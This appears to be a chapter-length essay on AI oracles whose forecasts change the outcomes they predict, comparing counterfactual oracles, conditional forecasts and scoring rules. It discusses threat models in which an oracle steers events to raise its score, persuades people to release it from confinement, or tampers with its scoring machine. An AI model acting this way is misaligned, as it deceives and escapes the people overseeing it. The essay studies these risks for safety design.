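Some of these forecasts now reach people who could act on them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies beside human experts' probabilities. Other systems bet on their forecasts, and large bets move market prices, which other people read as forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months.

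There appear to be no published tests of whether current language models exploit their influence on the outcomes they predict. Hudson's experiments used small networks and built the incentive into their training. Testing a deployed model would take a lot of data, because modest steering looks like ordinary overconfidence. Distinguishing a report of 65% from a true frequency of 61.25% by two standard errors would take about 675 campaigns. It would be more informative to compare forecasts of similar events, some of which react strongly to the forecast and others weakly, since an oracle that steers should distort its reports more where the reaction is stronger.

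## An AI oracle scored only on answers nobody reads

An oracle can raise its score by steering events only if somebody reads its answer before the outcome is known. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) therefore propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads. They make the pessimistic assumptions that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape from the computer that confines it, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to let it out.

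1. People ask about a quantity $F$ that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer $o$.
3. With a small probability, say 5%, a random event $E$ hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
4. After an erasure, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and pays the oracle $S(F,o)$ under a proper scoring rule.
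5. If there is no erasure, the oracle earns zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is $I_E\,S(F,o)$, where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. If the score is minus the squared error, the expected reward is

$$-\Pr(E)\,\bigl[(o-m)^2 + v\bigr],$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of $F$ given an erasure. Since nobody reads the answer in that case, neither $m$ nor $v$ depends on $o$, and the best answer is $m$. For the crowdfunding oracle, both the mean and the variance depended on the report, which is why exaggeration paid. Here an answer that talks readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because it can work only when the reward is already zero.

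*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy. The reward depends only on the other copy, and no arrow leads from the answer to events there.

### The price of wheat when nobody has a forecast

In the wheat market described earlier, the price falls to 4 dollars if nobody publishes a forecast, and 6 dollars is the only correct forecast if all the farmers believe it. Suppose the weather also moves the price up or down by about a dollar (a variance of 1), and 5% of answers stay hidden.

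| Answer (dollars) | Oracle's expected reward | Average price if all farmers believe the answer (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | 7 |
| 6 | −0.25 | 6 |
| 7 | −0.50 | 5.50 |

The oracle answers 4 dollars, which is correct only for a year without a forecast. The rain town is a more extreme case. If it rains there on 30% of the days when the office publishes nothing, the oracle always answers 30%, but it rains every time people read that forecast.

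The answer is still useful to a single farmer who reads it in private, because one farm hardly changes the price. A government could also use it as a warning, since it predicts what will happen if nobody acts. If farmers then plant less, the forecast will turn out wrong, but the warning will have worked. The answer is a poor guide when everyone treats it as next year's price and plans around it.

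Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not. For a company that would have earned 6, the network predicted 6, and the company earned 7.8 after the prediction was published. The only prediction that would have stayed correct after publication was 10.5.

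An oracle asked whether a new treatment works would get no feedback if doctors tried the treatment only after reading an encouraging answer, because nobody would try it when the answer was erased. Doctors have to test the treatment in those cases too.

### Predicting a sequence

Paul Christiano asked whether the design needs rewards at all, and Armstrong replied that a plain sequence predictor is enough. The predictor receives a record $h$ of past observations and predictions and forecasts the next observation $x$. Whenever an erasure hides a prediction, a special mark $e$ goes into the record. On every turn, the predictor gives its best forecast on the assumption that the mark comes next, whether or not it does. If no information leaks out, then for any two predictions $p$ and $p'$,

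$$\Pr(x \mid h, e, p) = \Pr(x \mid h, e, p').$$

A very simple predictor of this kind would publish the average wheat price for all past years when its forecast stayed hidden. That average would be close to 4 dollars.

Leaving out the mark gives an ordinary predictor, which can be right only if its forecast still holds after it is published. For wheat, a good predictor would forecast 6 dollars. The 2-dollar gap between the two forecasts is a rough measure of how much publication affects the price.

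### Several oracles at once

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if people can read another's. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer but people did read the other oracle's.

Suppose two oracles forecast the wheat price, each with its own 5% chance of erasure. When one answer is hidden, farmers still see the other answer $o$ 95% of the time. The best answer is then

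$$0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times (9 - 0.5\,o).$$

If both oracles give the same answer, it has to be 5.93 dollars, almost the fixed point of 6. Their answers again depend on how people react to a prediction, even though neither oracle has tried to influence anyone.

This makes the wheat forecasts more accurate, but it could be dangerous for a bank. The earlier bank had fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the chance of a run is 10% when depositors see no forecast, a single counterfactual oracle always answers 10%. Two oracles that each hide 1% of their answers could both answer 10% or both answer about 88%. In either case, neither could improve its expected score by changing its answer alone.

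If all the oracles shared one random draw, their answers would disappear together and each would again predict a world without forecasts, but every owner would have to cooperate. Even the owner of a single oracle needs some discipline. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question whose answer was erased, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein think operators would probably ask the same question repeatedly, perhaps in different words.

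One could instead ask what would happen in a world without any such systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that a predictor may have to predict what would happen in a world with no powerful AI systems. Hudson and Treutlein point out that nobody knows how to train for this, since no real question resolves in such a world. The answers would also be less useful, because a world without AI might still produce good safety research but not good policies for delaying advanced AI.

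They also suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if a much simpler oracle, with fixed answers, took its place. If the simple oracle always answers 5 dollars, the real one answers 6.50, the price that would follow. When farmers believe 6.50, the price becomes 5.75. The forecast is off by 75 cents, compared with 3 dollars in the original design, and the oracle has no fixed points to choose from.

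### What the training can guarantee

A capable system might work out that people usually read its answers, even if it has never been rewarded for an answer they read. It might then predict 6 dollars for wheat, or look for a self-fulfilling answer about the bank. Erasures discourage this, because such answers score badly whenever they stay hidden. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an article on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a similar method for training AI systems in general, which selects the training cases at random after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the selection, it can't behave well only on the cases used for training.

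This reply works well for average behaviour but offers less protection against rare disasters. With a 5% chance of erasure, people would read an average of 19 harmful answers before the first one was scored, and a single answer that persuaded them to release the oracle would be enough to cause a disaster.

The reply doesn't cover systems trained only on past events. Hudson and Treutlein note that such a system could learn to predict either what will happen or what would happen without its answer, and its training would not distinguish between them. One could tell the system that people have promised to look at its answer only if a random number allows it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers this better than asking the system to assume that nobody looks, but the approach works only if the system believes the number is truly random.

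Each erasure also deprives the owners of an answer, and rare erasures provide few scores. An oracle that forecasts one harvest a year, with a 5% chance of erasure, gets a score about once in 20 years. Asking about 100 crops at once would give 100 scores, but all from the same year's weather. The owners could first train the oracle on prices from before it existed and use erasures only to keep it up to date. They could also lose fewer useful answers by erasing only unimportant ones, but then the oracle could tell which questions count. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so nobody loses a real answer. The forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a year without a forecast, which no real erasure ever tests.

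The hardest objection to answer is that the system might learn the wrong goal. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, accepts that the design removes some dangers but disputes that it makes an oracle safe. Training might produce a system that also aims to raise its scores on future questions, and it could use the answers people read to steer them towards easier questions. Or the system might aim to raise the number that the scoring machine records, and try to tamper with the machine. Such a system would behave the same as one with the intended goal in every training case where tampering was impossible.

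Christiano replied that most training methods in use are known to optimize, at least roughly, only for the current case, and that gradient descent would not favour tampering. Dai partly agreed but still saw a difficulty, because the ideal system would try to match the outcome while acting as if it could not change it. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to avoid such goals without using erasures. They train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. People may later add observed effects to the data for a future predictor. The paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by multiplying the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others,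 by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share is one in a million and training increases it a hundredfold, the probability is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small but don't measure them, and they leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

These doubts apply to trained systems in general, so they are no reason to prefer an ordinary oracle to a counterfactual one. But they do mean that Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof is about the reward, not the system that training produces.

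### Forecasts for each treatment

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, keep the reaction from making the forecast wrong, without hiding the forecast. Suppose 5% of patients with a disease survive without a drug and 50% survive with it. The drug has serious side effects, so a hospital gives it only when the forecast chance of survival is below 10%. As in the Covid example, no single forecast is correct, but "5% without the drug and 50% with it" is correct whatever the hospital does.

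This works because the forecast affects survival only through the treatment. Write $F$ for the forecast, $A$ for the treatment and $Y$ for the outcome, and let $\text{do}(F)$ mean that someone publishes $F$. Then

$$P(Y \mid A, \text{do}(F)) = P(Y \mid A).$$

Once we know the treatment, the forecast makes no further difference. In the language of causal diagrams, $A$ *separates* the forecast from the outcome.

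Separation can fail in two ways. The forecast may affect the outcome other than through treatment, for example if patients who read an encouraging number stop exercising. Or something else may influence both treatment and survival. If doctors tend to keep the drug from frail patients, a forecast that makes them treat more people also brings more frail patients into the treated group, and survival in that group falls. In both cases, the remedy is for the oracle to make a separate forecast for each combination of treatment and the missing variable, which is exercise in the first case and frailty in the second. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only the causal diagram, separation is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists, because without it some process that fits the diagram has none.

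### Paying for honest conditional forecasts

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, an ordinary scoring rule may not reward it. Suppose the hospital now gives the drug whenever the forecast for survival *without* it is below 10%. If the oracle honestly forecasts 5%, the patient gets the drug and has an even chance of survival, so the expected quadratic score is 0.75. If it forecasts 10% instead, the patient goes untreated and has a 5% chance of survival, and the expected score is 0.95. The oracle scores higher when its forecast denies the patient the drug, because a likely death is easier to predict than an outcome with even odds.

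Unlike the lie about the company's unsold product, this lie is about the option the hospital takes. The outcomes count against it, but it still scores better than an honest forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a rule gives a higher score to a slightly wrong forecast of an easy case than to an honest forecast of a hard one, some way of making decisions will reward the wrong forecast.

Two remedies provably work. If the hospital always chooses the treatment with the better forecast, it can use the accuracy bonus described earlier, giving the oracle 1 point for each survivor plus a fraction of the ordinary score. With a fraction of 0.4, an honest oracle's expected reward is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.80$, while an oracle that steers the hospital away from the drug can expect at most 0.43. The fraction has to stay below 0.45, the difference in survival rates between the treatments, so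 the hospital needs some idea of that difference beforehand. The oracle may still understate survival under the treatment that patients don't receive.

The other remedy works for any way of choosing treatments. The hospital penalizes the oracle for estimated inaccuracy, as described earlier, and calculates the penalty separately for each treatment. The false 10% forecast then incurs an average penalty of 0.0025, while an honest forecast incurs none whether or not the patient gets the drug. This method doesn't require separation, as long as a correct forecast exists for the treatments that patients receive.

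Neither remedy checks the forecast for a treatment that nobody gets. If every treatment has some known chance of being chosen, the hospital can divide the ordinary score by that chance, as Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011. The score for a treatment given to one patient in ten is then multiplied by ten. The expected total no longer depends on how often the hospital uses each treatment, so the oracle gains nothing by steering the hospital's choice and does best by forecasting honestly for both treatments.

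### Two ways to remove the reaction

The counterfactual oracle also makes a conditional forecast. It predicts what will happen if its answer is erased, much as a medical forecast predicts what will happen if a patient gets a particular treatment. An erased answer has no effect on the outcome, just as a treatment forecast has no further effect once we know the treatment. Ordinary scoring works for the oracle because a random draw decides which answers are scored. A treatment forecast needs special scoring because it can influence which treatment the patient gets, and therefore which part of the forecast is scored.

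An erasure also blocks every route by which the answer could affect the outcome, including routes nobody has thought of. A conditional forecast blocks only the routes its variables cover, and a forecast can affect a bank run through too many routes to list.

A conditional forecast has the advantage of staying correct after people read it. A patient told "50% with the drug" can take the drug and have a 50% chance. But the forecast doesn't include how people will react. An oracle could correctly tell wheat farmers what the price will be for each possible area planted, and they would still have to guess how much everyone else will plant. They wouldn't have to guess if the oracle publicly forecast a price of 6 dollars.

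Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks an oracle should account for how people react to its answer. People consult an oracle in order to act on its answer, so the assumption that they never learn it is false as soon as they read it. Heitzig would have the oracle report a range determined by a rule set in advance, so that it doesn't choose among fixed points. Suppose the crowdfunding campaign with a success probability of $0.3 + 0.5p$ has a 50% chance if backers see no forecast. A counterfactual oracle reports 50%, but the chance rises to 55% once people believe it. Heitzig's oracle would report "50% to 60%", from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. Bengio and colleagues also allow for self-fulfilling forecasts, but they leave the choice among them to a separate program with explicit criteria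 that people can audit.

A hospital could also combine erasures with conditional forecasts. In a random 5% of cases, it would hide the forecast, toss a coin to choose the treatment, and score the oracle only on those patients. The oracle could not influence which treatment they got, so an ordinary scoring rule would reward honest forecasts for both treatments. The forecasts that doctors read in the other 95% of cases would stay correct, provided a forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of treatment. But about half the patients in the hidden cases would not get a drug that raises their chance of survival from 5% to 50%.
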